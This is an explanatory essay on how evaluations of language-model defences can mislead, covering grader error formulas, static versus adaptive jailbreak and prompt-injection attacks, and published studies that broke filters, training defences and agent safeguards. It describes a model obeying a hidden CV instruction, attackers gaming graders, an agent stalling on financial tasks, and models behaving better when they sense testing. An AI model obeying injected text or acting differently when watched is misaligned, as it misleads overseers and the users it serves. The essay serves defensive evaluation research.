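# Can evaluations of AI defences be trusted when the grader is unreliable?

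## What an evaluation of a defence measures

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. Users find ways round that training, so developers add further protection. A defence is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful action, such as a standing instruction to the model, a filter on its inputs and outputs, or more safety training. To learn whether a defence works, developers and outside researchers attack the defended system and count how many attacks succeed. A grader decides from each response whether the attack succeeded. The grader is usually another AI model, because people are slow and expensive. The count can be wrong because the attacks were weaker than a real attacker's, because the grader mislabelled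 responses, or both.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a company wants to know whether a new filter is worth installing. Its testers write 100 harmful requests and combine each with a known technique for getting past refusals. Before sending them, the testers write down a success criterion, which defines a successful attack as a response that gives specific, usable instructions for the harmful task. They send all 100 requests to the model without the filter and then with it, keeping one response per request each time, for 200 in all. The grader reads each response next to its request and marks it as a success or a failure. It marks 58 successes without the filter and 18 with it. The measured attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the grader marks as achieved, so the company reports a fall from 58% to 18%.

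Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a real test of this design. Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts and tried them on one of its models with and without trained filters. The measured attack success rate was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters required 23.7% more computation. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Any such report should include the change in refusals, since a filter that blocked every response would bring the attack success rate to zero. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain that few papers on defences report refusals of ordinary requests consistently.

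### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gets a model to do something it should refuse. The harm usually lies in the text the model returns.

In a prompt injection, text from a third party redirects a model that is working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack, whereas an indirect prompt injection requires the attacker to alter outside material that the model will read. Willison (2024) complained that people often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The distinction matters for grading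 because injections often target agents, which are models with access to tools such as email or a bank account, and a hijacked agent may leave a record of what it did.

### What the comparison assumes

The company can treat the fall from 58% to 18% as a measure of how well its filter works only if the requests represent the harm it is concerned about, the attacks are as strong as those real attackers might use, the grader applies the success criterion correctly, and the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

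Requests that an evaluation lists as harmful may be harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, and over 80% in some categories. One request asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly harmless. A model that answers a harmless request has not failed, and a filter that blocks it has prevented no harm. To build a better list for the *AI Security Leaderboard* of the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had two specialists rate each of 180 technical requests on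 whether it was feasible, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary uses, and whether an innocent rewording could get the same content. The specialists still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate and harmful uses overlap.

A measured rate describes only the attacks that the testers ran. Which attacks they should run depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Timm and colleagues used fixed attacks and left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the live system. They therefore present their standard as a minimum and write that meeting it does not guarantee a secure model. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence, may succeed much more often than fixed attacks.

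The grader stands in for the success criterion, but its verdicts can be wrong. Researchers want to know the true attack success rate, which is the share of responses to the attacks used that meet the criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues formally distinguish this rate from the estimate that the grader's verdicts provide. Researchers also have to choose the criterion. *Render Before Reading*, a 2026 study of prompt injection, used two for the same kind of harmful action. The strict one required the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the correct details, while the relaxed one also counted attempts. If an agent tried to send money but got the account number wrong, the attack would count as a success only under the relaxed criterion. Both criteria are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the defence.

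Results also depend on the test conditions. According to Beyer and colleagues, most researchers make the model pick its single most probable next word at every step, while deployed chatbots choose with some randomness, and a model that looks safe in the first setting can still produce harmful answers in the second. They also ran one attack on one small model under several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded when the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions, but the records of the runs showed that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail. The perfect score was partly due to this inaction, so the researchers added an instruction telling the agent that it had enough information to act. A model may also recognise that it is probably being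 tested and behave better as a result.

### Kinds of grader

The cheapest grader is a keyword rule, which searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The rule costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it doesn't assess what the response means. It therefore counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and nonsense without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

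A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort responses into harmful and harmless. It reads the whole response, often with the request. The labelled examples cost money, but running the classifier is cheap. It is less reliable on unfamiliar material, and Beyer and colleagues warn that attacks, and defences even more, can change a model's responses so much that they no longer resemble anything in the classifier's training data.

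Many researchers instead prompt a general language model with the request, the response and the grading criterion. This needs no training, so they can change the criterion at any time, but it requires at least one model call per response. Timm and colleagues make three calls to GPT-5.4-mini, which score how far the response complies, how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on content. A prompted model can also refuse to grade a response. When Anthropic used Claude to grade submissions in a public trial of its filters, Claude refused to grade about 1% of them.

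The choice of automated grader can change the result substantially. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several turns of conversation, the trained classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A prompted GPT-4.1-mini made far fewer such errors but agreed less with human labels. *MultiBreak* also used two newer graders, and the attack success rates measured with them differed by about 30% on two of the models.

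Evaluations of agents can sometimes avoid judging text. *AgentDojo* (2024) simulates a workplace with email, calendar and banking, and a program checks the state of the environment to see whether the attacker achieved their goal, such as sending an email or moving money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) relies on these checks because they avoid the unreliability of a model's judgement. However, someone must build the simulated environment and specify each forbidden outcome in advance, and the checks cannot detect harm that lies in what a model writes.

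Human graders read the full response and can apply a subtle criterion, but they make mistakes and are too expensive for most large tests. In the FAR.AI study, two people independently labelled a fifth of a 600-response sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers were experts in attacking models but had no special knowledge of chemistry or biology, so they judged whether a technical answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check, not whether it was correct. Researchers check automated graders against careful human labels like these, which are called reference labels.

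### Counting a grader's errors

Suppose the company now pays careful readers to label all 200 responses. They find 70 true successes, 60 without the filter and 10 with it. Set against the grader's verdicts, the counts are these:

| | Truly successful | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks "successful" | 63 | 13 | 76 |
| Grader marks "failed" | 7 | 117 | 124 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

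The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful attacks that the grader marks as successful, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly failed attacks that it marks as successful, here 13 of 130, or 10%. Precision is the share of its "successful" verdicts that are correct, here 63 of 76, or 83%.

A grader's precision depends on how many attacks actually succeed. Suppose the grader has the same TPR and FPR with and without the filter, and the filter cuts the true success rate from 60% to 10%. Without the filter, 54 of the grader's 58 "successful" verdicts are right. With it, only 9 of 18 are, so the filter is more effective than the verdicts suggest. Other patterns of error can make a defence look better than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a reported rise in an attack's success may also come from the grader's false positives.

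A grader can have a precision of 85% and an FPR of nearly one half on the same sample. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and marked 494 of them as successful attacks. The grader had marked 402 as successful, and the two agreed on 342 of those, so precision was 85% and TPR was 69%. By subtraction, the grader had marked as successful 60 of the 124 responses that the person considered failures, an FPR of 48%. The researchers deliberately filled the sample with responses that were hard for the grader to classify, so these figures do not describe its ordinary performance.

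The denominators of published error rates also need checking. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its grader had a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% on 270 human-labelled responses. The first rate is 26 missed harmful responses divided by all 270 responses, and the second is consistent with 10 false alarms divided by the same total. Combined with the reported precision of 94.4%, these counts imply about 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones. On the usual definitions, the grader therefore missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, more than three times the stated false positive rate.

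### Random noise and systematic error

A measured rate would vary even with a perfect grader, because another 100 requests would have given a slightly different count. Beyer and colleagues give a typical example, in which 75 successes in 150 trials produce a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. For the invented company, 18 successes in 100 give an interval of roughly 11% to 27%. More samples reduce this random noise. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 requests with the same measured rate would narrow it to about 17.2% to 18.8%.

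But the true rate in the example is 10%. The larger test converges on 18%, the rate at which this grader marks responses as successful, so the company becomes more confident in a wrong number. An error that pushes every repetition of the test in the same direction is systematic, and more samples will not remove it. Requests that miss the harm of concern and attacks that are too weak also cause systematic error. Chouldechova and colleagues use the social science terms "reliability" for freedom from noise and "validity" for freedom from systematic error. They consider validity the more serious problem in comparisons of attack success rates.

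The error bars on Anthropic's 4.4%, about 0.4 percentage points either way with 10,000 prompts, cover only sampling variation. They don't measure whether those prompts resemble what a determined attacker would try. The public trial provided some evidence about that. Over seven days in February 2025, 339 participants who had passed at least one question tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by the filters. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automated grader that told them immediately whether an answer was good enough. Even so, later adversarial testing by Anthropic also found weaknesses in that generation of filters.

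The 4.4% can still be correct as a description of 10,000 generated prompts and the verdicts on them. But a similar figure could come from a strong defence, weak attacks, or a grader that misses successful attacks, so a low measured rate does not by itself show that the defence is strong.

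## Why weak attacks make ineffective defences look strong

If the grader in the invented company's test had made no mistakes, it would have counted 10 successes among the 100 attacks on the filtered model. But a real attacker may use stronger attacks. The worst-case attack success rate is the true rate that the strongest attacker within the stated threat model would reach. Apart from sampling error, the test shows only that this rate is at least 10%.

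The argument is short. Write R(a) for the true success rate of an attack a. The worst-case rate is the largest R(a) among all the attacks that the threat model allows. Testers can try only some of them, and the largest value in part of a set cannot exceed the largest value in the whole set, so

worst-case rate ≥ highest R(a) among the attacks tried.

Further testing can raise this lower bound but cannot reduce it. Suppose the company tries a second technique, which succeeds on eight requests, including five on which the first had failed. The two techniques together succeed on 15 of the 100 requests, which raises the bound to 15%. Even many failed attacks therefore cannot show that a defence holds, although one strong attack can show that it fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that experiments cannot prove a defence robust, and that its evaluators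 should have tried as hard as they could to break it and failed.

The inequality applies only to true rates. The company's real grader reported 18% when the true rate was 10%, so enough false positives could push a measured rate above the worst case.

### Fixed test sets and the defences tuned to them

A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs prepared without regard to the defence under test. Researchers like static sets because they are easy to reuse and give every defence the same inputs. But the sets are usually public, and developers often train or adjust a defence on attacks much like those in the test. A filter that blocked every message containing one stock phrase would stop every attack that used the phrase but miss any that avoided it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence can score well against the hand-written injections in AgentDojo, the simulated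 workplace described above, by recognising superficial features of those texts. Defences that learn such features also reject harmless text that shares them.

In most of machine learning, a model that fits its training examples too closely is still of some use, because many future inputs will resemble those examples. Nasr and colleagues point out that security defences cannot rely on this resemblance, because attackers choose inputs that differ from the known ones.

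Some tests have been narrower still. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that the developers of StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, tested them mainly with a single injected instruction, to print one fixed phrase. When Jia and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, both defences proved vulnerable to existing attacks and more so to adaptive ones. They also criticise developers who judge a detector by its AUC alone. AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above clean inputs, but a detector in use needs a threshold, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that its developer will find a good one. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Jia and colleagues' figures for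 a detector called Attention Tracker. It had a perfect AUC on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the injections in another test, and all of them once the attack took the detector into account.

Testers can't solve the problem by picking whichever attack works best on an unprotected model. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed one filter before a model and another after it. They favoured the defence by setting the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products. The best existing attack never succeeded on a set of unambiguously harmful requests. A new attack aimed at the model and both filters succeeded on 71% of them, counting only responses that the grader rated maximally harmful. Yet the new attack had done worse than the existing one against the same model without filters.

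### The precedent in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting such images and bypassed all ten. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. A gradient indicates how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output, and the standard attacks followed it. These seven defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so the standard attacks failed even though images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around this, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

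Developers responded by testing their defences against their own adaptive attacks, but a developer can run such a test without trying hard enough to break the defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already been tested this way, a result that Ma and colleagues cite as a warning for work on agents.

Nasr and colleagues credit one approach with lasting robustness, in which developers keep generating new attacks against the model as it trains. It protects only against the type of attack used. Training on attacks collected in advance did not generalise.

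Defences for language models are in some ways harder to test than defences for image classifiers. A standard algorithm could find most weaknesses in image classifiers with little computation, but automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of computation, and skilled people often do better. If a well-known attack program finds no weakness in a new language model defence, that is much weaker evidence that the defence works than the same result would be for an image classifier.

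### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Against each defence, they used the automated method they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. They also ran a public competition for human attackers. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

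Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material, and RPO adds protective text that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Two different attack methods succeeded against RPO 98% and 96% of the time.

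Three more defences rely on training. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against both Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ. For MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but it reached 96% under adaptive attack.

Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. The adaptive attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more against the first three and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

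The last two defences depend on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel hides a secret in a test prompt and checks whether incoming text stops the model from repeating it. Nasr and colleagues still redirected the model to the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Their attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they used no information about the defence, and 95% when they used full knowledge of how it works.

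Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn against ranking all twelve by these figures. Seven of them can be compared on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in AgentDojo:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
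| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |

The table shows that even a fixed attack would have revealed that Spotlighting did almost nothing on this model. The 1% came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of the fixed attacks on its own. The static test was badly misleading about PIGuard and MELON, giving each a perfect score. PIGuard did hold up relatively well under adaptive attack, but with it the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks.

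Another model, GPT-5 Mini, resisted all of the fixed attacks with no defence at all, so those attacks could not have revealed whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences make a model no more robust, but this fits the other models they tried better than GPT-5 Mini. They expect a larger budget would raise success rates on GPT-5 Mini to the level of the others, but they didn't test this.

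More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions, but were not told whether a defence was present. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. On the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and the participants together succeeded on all of them. This comparison is uneven, because hundreds of people had more chances than a single run of a program. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios, one did better than the search, succeeding on 75%, and two did worse.

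An adaptive attack also tests the grader, because a program that searches for high scores will find the grader's mistakes as readily as the defence's weaknesses. In the StruQ experiments, the attacking model learned to raise its score in a way that gave no meaningful evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, and they warn that graders which are themselves models can be unreliable. Their check removes false positives but doesn't recover successes that the scoring missed. Missed successes would make the published attack success rates too low, so the conclusion that the defences failed would stand.

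### Web agents and weaker attackers

Later studies have repeated the exercise on other systems. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate websites by looking at screenshots. The attacker controlled a pop-up on the page and could revise it over up to ten rounds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, such as downloading a file, before any alarm. Zhang and colleagues checked this using page addresses, recorded actions and server logs rather than a language model grader. The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences.

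That average is a poor measure of the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Without any defence, the fixed pages succeeded 89% of the time on agents that could also read the page's code and 92% on agents that saw only screenshots. Most defences barely changed those rates. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in the screenshot, reduced them the most, to 16% and 24%, but adaptation raised them again to 81% and 78%. On the screenshot-only agents, two other defences that had helped against the fixed pages also lost much of their effect. Several of the defences that failed on the new fixed pages had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark, whose pop-ups state the malicious instruction openly. A fixed set of attacks can therefore expose a weak defence if those attacks differ enough from the ones the designers had in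 mind.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to zero. But the detector then raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agents and 77% for the others. The comparison figures come from the fixed pages, so the zero success rate doesn't show whether the detector would stop an attacker who adapts again.

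Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information than Nasr and colleagues had. It could see only whether an injection worked, and it did not know which defence was running. On agents built on GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences they tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker raised the success rate against four of these, including PIGuard, where it rose from 0% to 28%. This is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues obtained, but the models and attackers differed, and each figure is only a lower bound on how vulnerable the tested system is.

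### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Only Progent withstood the attacks in Ma and colleagues' test. Unlike the filters, it checks each action the agent proposes against explicit rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. An attacker may persuade the model to send money, but Progent blocks the transfer if the rules forbid it. CaMeL, a related system, turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside material, and then controls where data from that material can go.

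Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knew both methods would use the better one, so the lower bound on such an attacker's success rate remains 4.2%. The researchers acknowledge that their adaptive attack may have been weak. They tried a single hand-written template, and in one of the three simulated settings no attack worked even on the undefended agent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

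These defences also work best when the user's request determines in advance what the agent should do. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes and include useful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL was much less useful on these tasks because it depends on its initial plan. Progent's performance also dropped sharply, because accurate rules are hard to write for a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues mostly used a fixed attack, so their results are better evidence of lost usefulness than of worst-case security.

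Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their experiments. In most of their scenarios, the injected text could not influence the plan, so the attack would have failed by design. Such a design is a stronger basis for confidence than a low measured attack success rate, because the protection depends on how the system works and not on which attacks somebody tried. But it covers only some harms. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, controls on actions do not stop an injection from making the agent write a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated ways information could leak through it.

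### Budgets, knowledge and casual attackers

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, which is their answer to a company that says few of its attackers have a research laboratory's computers. They accept that a defence can be secure because of the computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is beyond current technology, as in cryptography. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't meet that standard.

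That is a fair answer to a developer who claims robustness, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether a filter is worth buying, which also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts before a first success from 13 to 46, counting only the scenarios where the attack eventually succeeded. A program can easily make 46 attempts, but not if the attacker's account is suspended after a few suspicious messages. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini without MELON and 0.4% with it. The participants were not a controlled sample, but a difference of that size would matter wherever each attempt carries a risk for the attacker.

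A success rate therefore needs to come with the number of attempts allowed. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive injections in coding work: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. A developer could advertise any of these as the model's attack success rate.

Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows exactly how a defence works, because designs leak and a secret is hard to replace once it is out. Critics may also doubt this assumption, and the experiments suggest that secrecy does help to some extent. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without full knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. McKenzie and colleagues prepared an attack on a substitute pipeline that succeeded on 33% of requests against the real one without any prior contact with it, compared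 with 71% when they could query it directly. Zhang and colleagues refined their pop-ups against one agent, and the same pop-ups succeeded on average between 84% and 95% of the time on two others.

Nasr and colleagues agree that a filter that stops only unsophisticated attackers is still useful as one part of a wider defence. If the expected attacker is someone who copies a published injection, the static column in the table is the relevant one. There, PIGuard cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 0%. That is a real benefit, but it has to be weighed against the ordinary tasks that the agent no longer completes.

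A defence may not stop even casual attackers. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 jailbreak prompts on six open models. They took most of the prompts from public sources such as Reddit and Discord, and did not adapt any to the defences. Llama Guard graded the responses, and three people checked a subset. With no defence, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded. With each of five defences that examine or alter the user's prompt, the rate was between 10.7% and 16.0%. Developers had built most of these defences to stop machine-generated attacks that contain odd strings of characters, but the prompts in this test were fluent English.

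The averages obscure how little room the defences had to improve safety. Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defence, and nearly all the successful attacks were on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues also report that some defences made models less safe. The largest effect was on Phi-4, where a defence called SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Their own data give a reason to doubt this finding. Another defence, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, flagged none of the prompts, yet the measured success rate on Phi-4 with that defence was 11%, down from 24%. The defence can't have caused this fall of 13 percentage points, so it must come from some other variation between the runs or in the grading, which may also explain the 14-point rise under SmoothLLM.

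## How grader errors distort the measured effect of a defence

Strong attacks don't guarantee a correct result, because the grader can miss attacks that succeeded and count attacks that failed. A short formula shows how the two errors combine. Let a now stand for the true attack success rate. True successes make up a share a of all responses, and failures make up the other 1 − a. Chouldechova and colleagues weight the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) by these shares:

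expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The rate is "expected" because the result of any single test varies a little by chance. With the invented company's TPR of 90% and FPR of 10%, true rates of 60% and 10% produce the 58% and 18% that it reported. The formula assumes one response per attack goal. Repeated attempts distort the rate further because each one is another chance for a false positive.

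### The floor under the measured rate

If no attack succeeds, a is zero and the measured rate equals the FPR. Improving the defence cannot lower the measured rate below this unless it also changes the grader's errors. Suppose a strong defence lets through 1% of attacks, and the grader has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. The measured rate is 0.8% + 4.95%, or about 5.8%. Roughly six in seven successes the grader reports are false.

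If the developers then improve the defence so that the true rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.1%. As the defence improves, the grader's errors account for a larger share of the measured rate. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, testers would need about 17,600 attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, compared with about 1,100 if the grader were perfect.

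If every attack succeeds, the measured rate equals the TPR, so with this grader a model with no resistance would score only 80%. A measured rate of exactly 0% shows that the grader raised no false alarms in that test, but it may have missed every successful attack.

### When the error rates stay the same

Suppose that the grader makes the same errors with and without the defence. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

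measured fall = (TPR − FPR) × true fall.

Suppose a defence cuts the true rate from 60% to 30%, and the grader has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. The measured rate then falls from 52% to 31%. This is a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 30, because the measured drop equals the true drop multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.7 here. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, the defended system will still get the lower measured rate in a large enough sample.

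The measured proportional reduction is also too small. This defence halves the true success rate, but the measured rate falls by only 40%, because false positives add the same floor to the rates with and without the defence, and that floor makes up more of the lower rate. A grader with no false positives would give the correct proportional reduction even if it missed many successes, since it would shrink both rates by the same factor.

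If a grader's error rates are the same on the defended and undefended systems, it understates the defence's effect, and the measured fall is a cautious estimate. A developer can't assume this if the defence changes how the model writes, because the grader may then make different errors on the defended system.

### When the defence changes the error rates

Differential error means that the grader's error rates differ between the systems under comparison. The measured fall then has extra terms:

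measured fall = (TPR − FPR) × true fall + (drop in TPR) × a₂ + (drop in FPR) × (1 − a₂).

Here TPR and FPR are the grader's rates without the defence, the drops are how much each rate falls when the defence is on, and a₂ is the true rate with the defence. The first term is the real effect, shrunk as before, and the other two come entirely from the grader.

Suppose a defence makes the model add warnings and disclaimers to its answers but leaves the harmful instructions intact. The true rate stays at 60%, but the grader misclassifies many of the hedged answers as refusals, so its TPR drops from 80% to 50%. The measured rate falls by 18 points, from 52% to 34%, entirely because the grader misses more harmful answers.

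A defence might cut the true rate from 60% to 20% by turning many of the model's answers into garbled text. The grader often marks this text as a success because it contains no refusal, so its FPR rises from 10% to 40%. The measured rate then falls by only 4 points, to 48%, even though the true rate fell by 40.

| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 80% | 10% | 52% |
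| Useless defence, hedged answers | 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| Useful defence, garbled answers | 20% | 80% | 40% | 48% |

A company that relied on the last column would buy the useless defence.

The formula multiplies the FPR by the share of attacks that fail, so false positives most affect the measured performance of defences that work well, making them look worse than they are. Missed successes mainly make weak defences look better than they are, because the TPR is multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed.

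Reporting a grader's overall accuracy is not enough, because a grader can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the grader has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. With 1,000 responses from each system, the 14-point gap would be more than six times its standard error, so the first system would appear significantly safer.

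Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, but false alarms raise the measured rate and missed successes lower it. The measured rate equals the true rate, plus the share of all responses that the grader wrongly marks as successes, minus the share that it wrongly marks as failures. A grader with 80% accuracy is wrong about 20% of responses. If all of those mistakes are missed successes, a true rate of 50% is measured as 30%, and if they are all false alarms, it is measured as 70%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that even with a fixed AUC, the measured rate still changes with the grader's threshold.

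### Evidence that models and defences shift the errors

A grader's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the mix of failed responses it grades. Suppose a grader never marks a plain refusal as a success but marks half of all garbled answers as successes. If a fifth of the failed responses are garbled and the rest are plain refusals, its FPR is 10%. If a defence raises the garbled share to four fifths, the FPR rises to 40%, even though the grader has not changed. An error rate measured when the grader was first validated therefore applies to a new system only if that system produces a similar mix of failed responses.

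Chouldechova and colleagues cite an early case from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely. Both of their graders, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often labelled these safe responses harmful, an error they rarely saw with other models. They gave no error rate, but the false positives made Claude 2.1 look easier to attack than it was. Comparing the two graders would not have exposed the error, since both made it.

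Graders have also misjudged garbled and empty responses. Huang and colleagues found that their grader counted responses as harmful when they contained only markers for an unknown word or the end of the text. The team removed these responses before calculating their results.

Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues later broke, resembles the hypothetical defence that garbles its answers. It trains a model to produce meaningless text when the model starts to generate something harmful. Beyer and colleagues report that Hughes and colleagues found more grader false positives on models with this defence than on models without it. Without hand checks, Circuit Breakers would have looked less effective than it was.

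Beyer and colleagues also ran two common graders, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, on more than five million responses. The attack success rates from the two graders differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models. The gap varied even among four models descended from Mistral 7B, two of which had received extra training as a defence. These varying gaps don't by themselves show that a grader's error rates change from system to system, because two graders with fixed but different error rates would also disagree by different amounts on systems with different true attack success rates. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from changes in the graders' error rates and how much from differences in the systems' vulnerability.

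*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares graders with human labels, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. On undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. In a balanced sample, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals twice the accuracy minus one, which gives −10 percentage points for Llama and +16 for Gemma. If the error rates stayed fixed, a negative value would mean that a defence that reduced the true rate of harmful responses would raise the measured rate.

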